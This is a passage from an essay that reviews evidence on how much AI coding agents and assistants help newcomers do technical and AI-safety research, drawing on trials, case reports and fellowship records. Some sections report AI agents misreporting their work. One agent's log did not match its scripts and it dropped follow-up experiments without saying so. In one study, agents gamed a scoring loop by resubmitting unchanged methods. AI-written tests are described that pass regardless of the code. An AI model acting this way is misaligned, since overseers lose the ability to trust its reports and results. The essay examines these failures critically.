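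Hong and colleagues' participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks of the trial. A repeat of the trial might find a larger benefit, because newer models probably give fewer wrong details and people have become more used to working with them. But a better model still can't do the manual work or speed up a slow procedure.

### Why some tasks gained more

One of the two biology trials took place in a laboratory and the other on computers, but Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) suggests that the physical setting may matter less than how soon people see their mistakes. Eight of the company's staff, none of them robotics experts, spent a day programming robot dogs to fetch a beach ball, in one team of four with Claude and one without. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six, and Claude's team took about half the time on the tasks both completed. Anthropic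 was testing its own product on only two small teams, so the exact figures mean little. Its staff also use Claude every day, so losing it probably slowed the second team more than it would slow most people.

The robots were physical, but the teams controlled them through code and could see almost at once whether a command had worked. The laboratory tasks involved procedures lasting several days, so a novice might wait a long time to find out that an answer was wrong. If speed of feedback explains the difference, AI should help a newcomer most with experiments she can run and change within minutes, like the one in Nanda's exercise on happy and sad prompts. It should help her less with a long training run, which is digital but slow and expensive to repeat.

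Even quick feedback helps only when it exposes the error. Claude's team trained a program to recognise its green ball. The program worked in testing but had trouble recognising the ball on artificial green grass, and the team could see the robot hesitate. A safety experiment can have a similar flaw that is harder to notice. For example, a detector of deceptive answers that has actually learned to detect long ones may still score well and give researchers no reason to suspect a problem.

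Longer tasks make this worse, as in the earlier example of reviewers checking ten components or fifty. None of these trials separates the effects of length, feedback and physical work, so we can only guess at their relative importance. Researchers could separate them by giving newcomers short and long versions of the same digital experiment and delaying the results for some participants.

The team with Claude used Opus 4.1, which needed human help with the robot. In a second phase, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had a newer Claude model try the tasks alone. Once a model can do a task by itself, comparing novices with and without it mostly measures the model's ability. The novice then contributes by setting the right task and noticing wrong results.

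### Beginners with coding agents

No published trial appears to have compared the work of complete beginners who had coding agents with that of beginners who had none. Two trials from 2026 come close. In one, by Balepur and colleagues, students built a web game with an agent that ran on GPT-4.1, but they were computer science students with an average of 5.4 years of coding experience. Prior knowledge made no clear difference to their games, though that doesn't show how well someone who can't read the code at all would do.

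*Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026) has more suitable participants, 58 first-year engineering students with limited formal computer science experience. One of the two groups is also relevant because it practised getting a model to write code. But the trial compares a 45-minute lesson in prompting with an ordinary laboratory class of the same length, so it tests a teaching method rather than the value of an agent.

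This gap in the evidence is serious because the boldest claims about quick learning are about beginners using agents. The trials of chat assistants may understate both what these beginners can now produce and how much of it they would accept without understanding it. For now, newcomers and their employers have to rely largely on their own impressions of how much AI helps.

### How well people judge the help they get

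Those impressions can be badly wrong. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Sixteen programmers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect is the percentage change in working time,

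*S* = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The programmers expected −24%. When they had finished, they believed it had been −20%. The measured result was +19%. For a task that took an hour without AI, they thought AI had cut the time to 48 minutes, when it had actually increased it to about 71. Outside experts had done no better, with economists predicting −39% and machine learning researchers −38%.

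The slowdown finding is now out of date, and it was never good evidence about newcomers. These programmers knew their code extremely well, so an assistant had little to tell them, and their projects had strict standards. A newcomer facing unfamiliar code has much more to gain. The programmers' misjudgement is more relevant to her. They thought the assistant had sped them up when it had slowed them down, despite years of experience of how long such tasks took, and she has no such experience to compare with.

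METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first.

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the real saving is probably larger than these figures. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that took two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. In a hypothetical case where AI shortens eight of ten equally long tasks by 4% and the other two by half, it saves about 13% overall, but a programmer who withholds those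 two will appear to save only 4%.

METR had also cut the trial's pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any single task had taken. METR therefore calls its new estimates unreliable and is redesigning the study. In a progress report, METR (2026) concluded that more recent models do speed programmers up materially. That is a reasonable reading of the change since early 2025, but nobody yet has a trustworthy figure for the size of the effect.

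People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may build an interactive display of her data in a tenth of the usual time, although her project hardly needed one. A newcomer who judges her progress by how many experiments she finishes could overrate it in the same way.

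Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR (2026) separately analyzed seven staff members' Claude Code sessions from January 2026 and estimated that the tool had made them 1.5 to 13 times faster on those tasks. It treats this as a soft upper limit, since people choose to use an agent where it helps most.

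Longer experience may correct some of this optimism. Wiles's consultants became more confident in ChatGPT after a few hours of using it. Between the second and eighth weeks of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have. Unlike the consultants, the laboratory participants had weeks of failed attempts to learn from.

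People also seem to judge their understanding more accurately than their speed. In the web game trial, students who used the agent rated their understanding of their code lower than chatbot users did, and Balepur and colleagues found that such ratings tracked students' actual scores. Most still preferred the agent. A newcomer who feels she doesn't understand her experiment should therefore take that feeling seriously, even if the work seems to be going quickly.

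## Case reports of research and engineering done through AI agents

In 2026 a hobbyist with a few free hours a week left an interpretability project to a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code. The agent worked for about 36 hours on a powerful GPU, and the hobbyist was present for only a couple of them. The agent produced a great deal of output, but the hobbyist couldn't vouch for any of it.

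The project was about soft prompts. A language model converts each token of an ordinary prompt into a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a set of such numbers that training adjusts directly until the model behaves as wanted. The numbers needn't match any words, so people can't read them. The hobbyist wanted to know whether a program could rewrite a soft prompt as a weighted mixture of ordinary ones, such as 70% "be brief" and 30% "write like a lawyer". The hobbyist also wanted to know whether people would understand the mixture and whether the model would respond to it as it did to the soft prompt. The agent also looked at whether a soft prompt can imitate a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour.

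The tentative answers were "kinda" for the mixtures and "not really" for the LoRA. Much of the work looked solid in the agent's research log, but some of the scripts the hobbyist opened did things only loosely related to what the agent had logged. The agent had also skipped obvious follow-up experiments without saying so, including ablations, which remove one part of a method to see whether it matters. The hobbyist could see no mistakes in most of the work, but the parts they checked contained just enough surprises to make them distrust the rest.

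The hobbyist doesn't seem to have lacked programming skill. They found reviewing AI-written code only slightly annoying in projects they knew well, but far worse in an unfamiliar subject. This supports the view that newcomers need background, though in the research area rather than in programming. The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because a specialist who had watched only two of the 36 hours might not have vouched for the results either.

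### The port of Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger project, in which Sumner used AI agents to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. He thinks the same job would have taken three engineers about a year. People now use the Rust version.

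Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used an unreleased Claude model, so his estimate of the time saved is an employee's claim about his employer's product. There is stronger evidence that the new version works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, so Anthropic is shipping the port to its customers.

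Sumner's knowledge mattered most before the agents wrote anything. He decided to translate the code almost line for line and leave improvements for later. He also chose to translate everything at once, because he had ported a similar program by hand when he first built Bun and thought a gradual port would create a lot of temporary code. He spent three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, then tried the resulting guide on three files before having the agents translate all 1,448. A newcomer might well think of a trial run but would be less likely to know which kind of port goes wrong.

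He also watched the agents for most of the 11 days. When they started adding long comments to excuse clumsy workarounds, he told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification, and the comments stopped within hours.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents finished the first translation in about two days and then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors. Most of the remaining time went on making the program behave like the old one. Bun's existing test suite, which had over a million checks, helped Sumner greatly with this. The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and a person could follow that progress without knowing Rust.

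The tests and the reviewers still missed some errors. For each change, at least two more copies of Claude saw only the new code and were told to find faults in it. They caught errors that had compiled and looked plausible, such as code that released memory while another library was still using it. Yet Sumner lists 19 known regressions, which are things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. One was a silent error that got past an expert. A line of code both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Zig runs such a line every time, but the Rust version used a kind of check that is left out of the finished program, so the file was never added. The code still worked in the version that developers use for debugging.

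The case shows that agents can complete a very large specialised engineering project when an expert directs them and thorough tests exist. It can't show which mattered more, because Sumner had both. The tests also took years of work by people who knew what Bun should do. The hobbyist had no comparable tests, because there was no earlier version of the soft-prompt study to compare the new one with.

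### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also let the agents decide what to try. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers, gave it to Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the original papers to grade the result as they would a conference submission. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and time on rented GPUs. One question was how the personas, or characters, that language models take on are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for.

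The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable draft. Nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The authors rejected both papers anyway.

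| | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent had picked the personality traits by hand, used small datasets without much justification, and measured success in a way that may have been circular. In the other study, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both reviewers also found the papers very hard to read.

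The logs show that the persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, often for the same reasons that Africa and Nguyen later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started over, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

A newcomer watching the agents could have improved on some of this, because no special training is needed to see that a paper has failed review ten times or to tell an agent to use the rest of its budget. Deciding what to do instead would have been harder. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but the authors spent months getting from those ideas to a finished paper.

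Africa and Nguyen knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated the study of tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent program, Codex, and saw most of the same failures. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5, which may do better.

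### Agents with a score to improve

Agents have done much better when their task came with a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of agents to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents, which also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw how its scores changed. They repeated this for up to two days.

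Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks. If a model scored *b* before training and *s* afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the method closed this share of the gap:

*c* = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* shares together and takes the *n*th root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would score 40%, while one that closed 80% and 0% would score zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

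Scores rose for all ten behaviours, and for each, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

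Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If all the methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best of 150 would score about 8 points too high. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per behaviour, would score about 3 points too high. Researchers at leading companies might also have had stronger ideas with more time and a stronger incentive. The agents had a low baseline to beat on three of the seven behaviours, where no human idea scored above zero while keeping the model's general abilities intact.

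Their result from 30 further runs is harder to dismiss. Agents that started from one of the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction. So a newcomer may not need an experienced researcher to suggest a method for a problem with good measurements.

But experienced people had chosen the measurements. When Chen and colleagues let agents work towards a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other benchmarks. They also had a second model inspect every method for cheating before it ran, but a later check of all 1,601 attempts still found cheating in 39. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score. A newcomer who set up the same loop with one benchmark and no inspection could easily get a rising score that meant very little. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes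 the agents' model, but the team has published its code, so outsiders can check the result.

### Newcomers whose work was useful

Newcomers have had successes too, mostly on tasks with a clear specification. A former iOS engineer changing careers added MORU Bench, a test of how AI models reason about moral uncertainty, to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. It was the engineer's first project with Claude Code, and was written in Python rather than the engineer's usual Swift. The work took less than three weeks, and the code was accepted into Inspect.

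This is a real contribution that passed outside review. It also suggests that much of an engineer's earlier training can carry over, because the engineer thought the work was similar to their old job, with the same need for good tooling and thorough tests. Accepting the code doesn't mean anyone judged whether MORU Bench measures moral reasoning well.

BlueDot offers a course in which participants publish a project in 25 hours. It reports that some have reproduced findings from METR, fixed problems in the interpretability software library TransformerLens, or repeated evaluations in Inspect. These are sensible choices for people who follow BlueDot's advice to leave the coding to AI in a short sprint, because they can check the results. They can compare reproduced findings with the published numbers and test whether a repair fixes the fault. However, the examples come from the course's advertising,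 so they are likely to be among the best.

Some amateurs have gone further and let the agent run the research. Goedecke, the software engineer who criticised the Trio trial, tried this with Codex. In a passage that rbstp (2025) reposted in *Vibe Research*, he says the agent changed a training script, did three or four runs in about 20 minutes and suggested what to try next, and he usually just picked one of the suggestions. He says he couldn't have done the research unassisted and that a real AI researcher would have got a lot more out of the tool.

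A small experiment is easier to check. One researcher gave Claude Code a rough idea about how to prompt a model, and the agent turned it into a test of two factors, each present or absent. It then wrote the code, made 400 calls to a model and had eight more agents evaluate the answers. This took about a day and two hours of the researcher's time. The evaluating agents' mistakes could have affected the result, but a person can read a good sample of 400 answers in an evening, which isn't possible with 36 hours of training runs.

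None of these is a new finding that experts in the subject examined and accepted. Such a finding from a newcomer who relied on AI would be the most direct support for quick learning, but clear public examples are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that they don't exist, because newcomers may prefer not to mention how much AI helped them, and experts rarely have time to review a stranger's project closely.

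### Scientists in other fields

Scientists outside AI have had the same problem checking an agent's work. Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical calculation using only text prompts. The resulting paper took two weeks and more than 110 drafts, and he would normally have needed a year. He considers the paper rigorous, but he found Claude sloppy enough that he needed his knowledge of physics to judge whether its work was right.

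Jones (2026) interviewed scientists with very different levels of programming skill for *Vibe coding for science*, a feature in *Nature*. Rosemarie Wilton, a molecular biologist who has never coded, uses AI to test ways of processing data on viruses in wastewater. If one works well, she would have her laboratory's programmers write it properly before any results go to the state health department. A safety team could easily divide its work in the same way, using AI to explore quickly and trained people to write the version that others will rely on.

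Results can be worse when code reaches users before its errors are found. Manuel Corpas, a genomicist, used AI to build a library of bioinformatics tools in two days, and people downloaded it 5,000 times in two weeks. Some testers were horrified by misleading output, including bad medical advice. Volunteers have been correcting such errors, but only when somebody notices them.

The psychologist Richard Morey asked an AI for a graphic based on the *t*-test, a standard way of checking whether a difference could be due to chance, and found an error that most people would have missed. The AI labelled the result a *t*-test, but the code used the *z*-test, a simpler method that is nearly right for large samples and wrong for small ones. With five measurements, a *t*-test at the usual 5% level requires a result at least 2.78 standard errors from zero, while the *z*-test requires only 1.96. A researcher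 who uses the *z*-test after estimating the spread from those same five measurements will find an effect about 12% of the time when none exists. With 30 measurements, the rate is about 6%, and she would probably never notice the mistake.

Morey has been coding for decades and studies statistics, so he knew what to look for. Someone without his background could catch the mistake by generating thousands of small samples with no real effect and counting how many gave a significant result. An agent can do this in seconds, but only if someone thinks to ask for it. Jesse Meyer, an analytical chemist whom Jones also interviewed, warns that the tests an AI writes for itself sometimes pass no matter what the code does.

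Trained researchers made unnoticed errors long before AI wrote their code. Jones cites a 2016 study which found that Excel had turned gene names into dates or numbers in the supplementary files of around a fifth of genomics papers. A newcomer's AI-written analysis therefore doesn't have to be perfect to match ordinary practice, though nobody has measured how close it comes.

### Why cases can't give a success rate

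A single success proves that something can be done, and a well-documented failure can show how things go wrong. But case reports don't show how likely the next person is to succeed, because people choose what to write about. For example, if 1,000 newcomers try a research project with an agent, 50 might get a sound result. If half of those 50 and 2% of the other 950 write about it, readers will see 25 successes and 19 failures. The success rate will appear to be over 50%, when it is actually 5%. The apparent rate would be even higher if some of the 950 wrongly believed that they had succeeded.

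Kirgis and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing their two questions before they knew how the agents would do. But with only two questions, even agents that could produce an acceptable paper half the time would have both papers rejected in one study out of four. The explanation of how the agents failed is more informative than the number of rejections, especially because a different model failed in similar ways.

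The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of background. Sumner had more expertise than the hobbyist, but he also had a newer model, a far bigger budget, a million checks and eleven days to pay attention to the work. In a fair comparison, several people with different training would use the same agent on the same project, and specialists would check the results for errors without knowing who produced them.

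### Whether judging still takes an engineer

Even so, given these cases, it is hard to argue that a newcomer must be able to write all the code herself. Agents handled the programming in every case, including work that most of the collaborators in Kirgis's survey expected agents to fail at. People mainly chose the task, set up the checks and decided whether to believe the result.

Knowledge of the subject seems to help most with this. Anthropic analyzed how people use Claude Code and found that experts in a task's subject succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors, and that coding skill didn't have the same effect. The figures fit what happened to Schwartz and the hobbyist, but they don't prove that expertise caused the success, because Anthropic was studying its own product and experts may choose different tasks from other people.

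This helps a biologist who wants to test what a model knows about biology. It helps less if she wants to study how models learn, because the subject is then machine learning and much of what she has to judge is engineering. In distributed training or security, knowing the subject is nearly the same as knowing the system. Better agents may write the code for her in those areas without making it easier for her to tell whether the work is sound.

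Agents may also learn to do more of the judging. The AI reviewers in Kirgis's study raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but buried the serious ones among minor complaints. Both papers were poor, so we can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise bad work or reject everything. Testing them on some good papers too would settle this. If they passed, a newcomer could rely on them for much of what she can't yet judge.

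In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI-run safety research could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Their reason is that much of the research consists of vaguely defined tasks whose results are hard to check. They support this with argument rather than measurement, but Chen and colleagues accept that their own success may not extend to such tasks.

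A newcomer can make some vague tasks easier to check by planting an answer she already knows. The hobbyist, for instance, could have blended two ordinary prompts in fixed proportions and asked the agent's program to recover them. If the program failed, the hobbyist would not have needed to read the rest of the log. If it succeeded, the hobbyist would still have had to judge whether a handmade blend is enough like a trained soft prompt, which is easier with a fair amount of knowledge about how language models learn.

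## Records of learners, fellows and hires, and what employers say

Records from programming practice websites and fellowships give a better idea than case reports of how often newcomers succeed, because the websites have data on users who do badly as well as those who do well, and the fellowships have the number of applicants they turned away. These records are still subject to selection effects, because learners chose how to practise and programmes chose whom to admit.

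### Eight years of practice on Codeforces

Codeforces is a website where anyone can practise short programming problems and enter contests. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025. That period includes the release of GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, in 2021 and ChatGPT in 2022. Codeforces lets people use AI freely when they practise. It has banned AI in contests since September 2024 but can't enforce the ban.

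Yao linked 2,480 of the users to the published rosters of two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams and the International Olympiad in Informatics for school pupils. Contestants in the finals of both contests work under supervision and without AI, and they must first pass qualifying rounds that also bar AI. The other 7,939 users had all reached a Codeforces rating of at least 1,400, so none was a complete beginner.

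Yao couldn't see who used AI and had to infer it from the way people submitted their solutions. Someone working alone typically submits a program, learns that it failed, finds the bug and tries again within minutes. Someone who pastes in an AI's solution often passes the first time. If it fails, she may take longer to try again because she didn't write the code. Yao combined three such habits into a score, roughly

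*s* = 0.61*f* − 0.54*m* − 0.58*q*,

where *f* is the share of problems a user solves on the first attempt, *m* is her median number of attempts per solved problem, and *q* is how often she retries within 30 minutes of a failure. Each is first rescaled to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. A high *s* is meant to indicate practice with AI.

Skill alone doesn't seem to produce the pattern, although a good programmer might also solve more problems on the first attempt. Before AI was available, users with higher ratings had, if anything, slightly lower scores. But the score is still a rough guide at best to how much AI any one person used. People who joined between 2019 and mid-2021, before either AI tool came out, solved as many problems on the first attempt as later arrivals did at the same stage of their careers. The later arrivals did better than the earliest group on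 hard problems but not on the easiest ones, where AI was most likely to be right. Yao accepts that AI alone doesn't explain the change in habits.

### Slower growth outside the elite

Codeforces ratings, like chess ratings, rise when a user does better in contests than her rating predicts. For the 6,690 users still practising regularly, Yao compared average ratings before and after ChatGPT's release, adjusting for where each person had started. Among users not on a roster, those with a score one standard deviation higher gained about 18 points less, which is about 6% of the average gain of 300 points. Among roster members, the difference was about 4 points and could easily be due to chance.

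The table shows how many rating points went with each extra unit of *s*, depending on when people entered their first rated contest.

| First rated contest | Not on a roster | On a roster | *p* for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2018 | −3.8 | −2.7 | 0.86 |
| 2019 to June 2021 | −10.7 | −0.2 | 0.08 |
| June 2021 to 2024 | −23.1 | +13.7 | 0.04 |

The gap grows with each later group, as one would expect if AI slowed down people who relied on it while they were learning. But only 260 roster members joined after June 2021, so the +13.7 is very uncertain.

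The evidence that elite programmers avoided the slowdown is weaker than the evidence that it affected others. For roster members as a whole, the 95% confidence interval runs from −10.9 to +6.1 points per unit, so their true figure could be almost as bad as the −12.2 for everyone else. Roster members were also more likely to drop out of the comparison because they had stopped practising (43%, against 34% of the others). When Yao counted people as active after just one practice submission, a higher score was associated with significantly slower growth among roster members too.

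Even the stronger finding is an association, because people chose how to practise. A user who is losing interest may stop retrying failed problems and also improve more slowly, with no AI involved. Yao found much the same gap between the groups after adjusting for how much people practised, but this can't rule out differences in motivation. Among users off the rosters, those whose habits had moved further towards the AI pattern didn't gain less than those whose habits had moved less. If AI practice itself slowed learning, we would expect some sign of it in this group, unless people who used AI well offset those who used it badly.

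Ratings also measure people relative to each other. If everyone improves by the same amount, nobody's rating changes, so a user who fell behind may still have learned more than she would have in 2019.

### Contests without AI

Yao compared contestants' practice habits with their results at the ICPC finals, where they had no AI. The analysis covers 444 contestants from 2023 to 2025, 67 of whom had joined Codeforces after Copilot came out. Among those 67, people whose habits had shifted further towards the AI pattern were on slightly better teams. Each additional standard deviation of shift was associated with about 0.12 more problems solved (*p* = 0.055), compared with an average of 4.8. Three team members share each score, so it is only a rough measure of any one member's ability. Results from the informatics olympiad were similar in direction but too noisy to provide much further evidence.

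Yao suggests that some learners let AI replace their practice while others use it to get more out of practice, and that the qualifying rounds keep the first group out of the finals. This fits the randomised trials, in which people who handed over the work learned less than people who asked for explanations. This selection also means that results from the finals can't show whether AI helps the average learner. Suppose 100 people start practising with AI, 90 learn less and fail to qualify, and ten learn more and reach the finals. Anyone who looked only at the finalists would conclude that AI helps people learn. Contestants also train with teammates and often with coaches, who may matter more than AI.

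Yao cites an experiment by Autor and colleagues that tests the value of background more directly, because it assigned AI at random. Patent lawyers worked with or without AI for three months and then did a task without it. Only senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers who had used AI showed no average gain, but their scores were more often either poor or good than those of juniors who hadn't. If research is similar, experience helps people learn from AI and newcomers' results will vary a lot, but drafting patents is very different from debugging a training run.

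Learning from mistakes is also unusually easy on Codeforces, because users find out within moments whether their program works. A newcomer to safety research quickly finds out whether her code works, but not whether her experiment measured the right thing.

### Who gets into a five-week course

AI safety's own courses and fellowships keep records of people much more like the newcomers in the dispute. ARENA, the alignment engineering course, received 571 applications for its full-time programme in London in May and June 2026. It reports both 30 and 35 as the number of places it offered, so the admission rate was 5% or 6%. Applicants took a coding test and had an interview.

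Few of the 26 people who finished were new to technical work. Twelve had or were working towards a doctorate, eight a master's degree and six a bachelor's. Eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. But only four had more than a year's experience as professional software engineers, and some had trained in fields as far from AI as epidemiology and particle physics. ARENA says the course isn't truly entry-level. Its results mostly show what people with years of academic training can learn in five weeks.

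On a ten-point scale, participants' average rating of their own ability rose from 3.7 to about 6.4 in mechanistic interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning, and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluating language models. These are good gains if they are real, but nobody tested the participants before and after. METR's first trial showed that even experienced programmers can be wrong about whether a tool has helped them.

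The participants also guessed how long the same material would have taken them without teaching.

| Topic (one week each) | Estimated weeks alone |
|---|---|
| Basics of neural networks | 2.6 |
| Interpretability | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 |
| Evaluating language models | 1.3 |

Participants estimated that learning ARENA's material alone would have taken them a total of 9.6 weeks. ARENA compares this with the course's five weeks, but participants spent the fifth week on projects. Their estimates therefore imply that they learned about 2.4 times as fast during the four weeks of teaching as they would have alone. If they are right, people like them could cover the material alone in about ten weeks, which supports the claim that they can learn the basics quickly. One participant said that the main benefit wasn't speed but "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".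 Another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of it alone.

Estimates of how long it would take to learn ARENA's interpretability material alone fell from 3.5 weeks to 3.2 and then 2.4 over the latest three courses. AI tutors may be making it easier to learn alone, but the latest group was also the most academically senior that ARENA has had, and the course material had changed.

Six participants had full-time safety jobs lined up when the course ended, but all six had secured them before it started, so none of these offers resulted from the course. Another six were applying for jobs, and two of those applications came about because the applicants attended ARENA.

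### What an 80% job rate means

MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers, reports a much larger record. Over four years it has had 446 fellows, who have co-authored more than 150 papers. About 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. In another copy of its call for applications, MATS gives the 80% figure only for people who finished before 2025, so it is weak evidence about newcomers who learned with the latest AI.

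It also doesn't show how many of them needed the fellowship. Suppose 80% of a programme's fellows find safety jobs, and 60% of equally strong applicants it rejected find them too. Of 446 fellows, about 357 would have safety jobs, but about 268 of them would have had one anyway, so the programme would account for about 89 of the jobs, or 20% of all fellows. The 60% is invented, and MATS's real contribution could be larger or smaller.

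Comparing fellows with everyone who was turned away would give the wrong answer. If only 25% of all rejected applicants found safety jobs, the programme would appear to add 55 points, but most of that gap would exist because it had picked the stronger applicants. A fairer comparison would use the waiting list. An unsigned analysis of MATS (2026) admissions, which may not come from MATS itself, puts the summer 2026 intake at about 2,200 applicants, 120 offers and 63 people on the waiting list. The last people to get a place were probably much like those on the list who never got one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60%, researchers would need

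*n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 78

people in each group. Two years of admissions might be enough.

Even if a gain of 20 points were real, not all of it would come from learning. A survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025 received 123 responses and gave alumni the chance to say what the fellowship had done for them. Thirty-two named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A self-taught newcomer might gain the same skill but still lack the other three benefits. Alumni chose whether to respond, and successful ones were probably more likely to.

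About 64% of the 106 surveyed alumni whose cohort was known had published something since MATS, but only 33% of the latest cohort had. Recent fellows had had less time to publish, so the lower figure doesn't mean that they were worse researchers.

A job in the field doesn't always involve safety research. In an October 2024 analysis, MATS listed alumni who worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage of building a language model, and counted this as work on AI capabilities. A better record would show what people do in their jobs and whether others can rely on that work.

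### Nanda's fellows

Nanda supervises MATS fellows and has seen several groups of newcomers start research. In September 2025 he wrote that his fellows of six months earlier had been strikingly better than those of a year earlier, and that better language models explained a good chunk of the difference. His testimony is useful because he saw the work closely, but he was comparing different people, so stronger applicants or his own growing experience as a supervisor may account for part of the improvement. He was also judging work they did with AI, not what they could do without it.

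He also says that people totally new to interpretability can often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months. If so, people can learn a research area quickly, at least in a young field with good teaching material. But people new to interpretability may already have technical experience. MATS's fellows range from undergraduates to professors, and Nanda chooses his own.

They also work full time with a mentor. When he began supervising, Nanda was surprised by how much a weekly meeting helped. He considers pressing fellows to abandon failing projects one of the most valuable things he does for them. Fellows in the summer 2026 programme also got a research manager, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. Someone who learns alone with AI has none of this. The success of his fellows is therefore decent evidence that carefully chosen newcomers can do research within months when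 they have AI and an expert to guide them, but much weaker evidence that AI can replace the expert.

Published papers can also be wrong. Nanda is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false. He also points to an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which a second committee would have rejected half of the papers that the conference had singled out as especially good. Paper counts show how quickly newcomers learn to produce work that reviewers accept, but someone would have to repeat the experiments to find out whether the results are sound.

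### What selectors look for

Nanda compares hiring to a bet that managers make with very little information, while every applicant tries to look like a perfect fit. Managers therefore want evidence that is hard to fake. He thinks the best evidence is good public research, whether the applicant did it during a prestigious doctorate or alone. An interview may then only have to confirm that the applicant can write code and run experiments. The tests that 80,000 Hours collected from DeepMind and Anthropic were also about what applicants could build rather than what they had studied.

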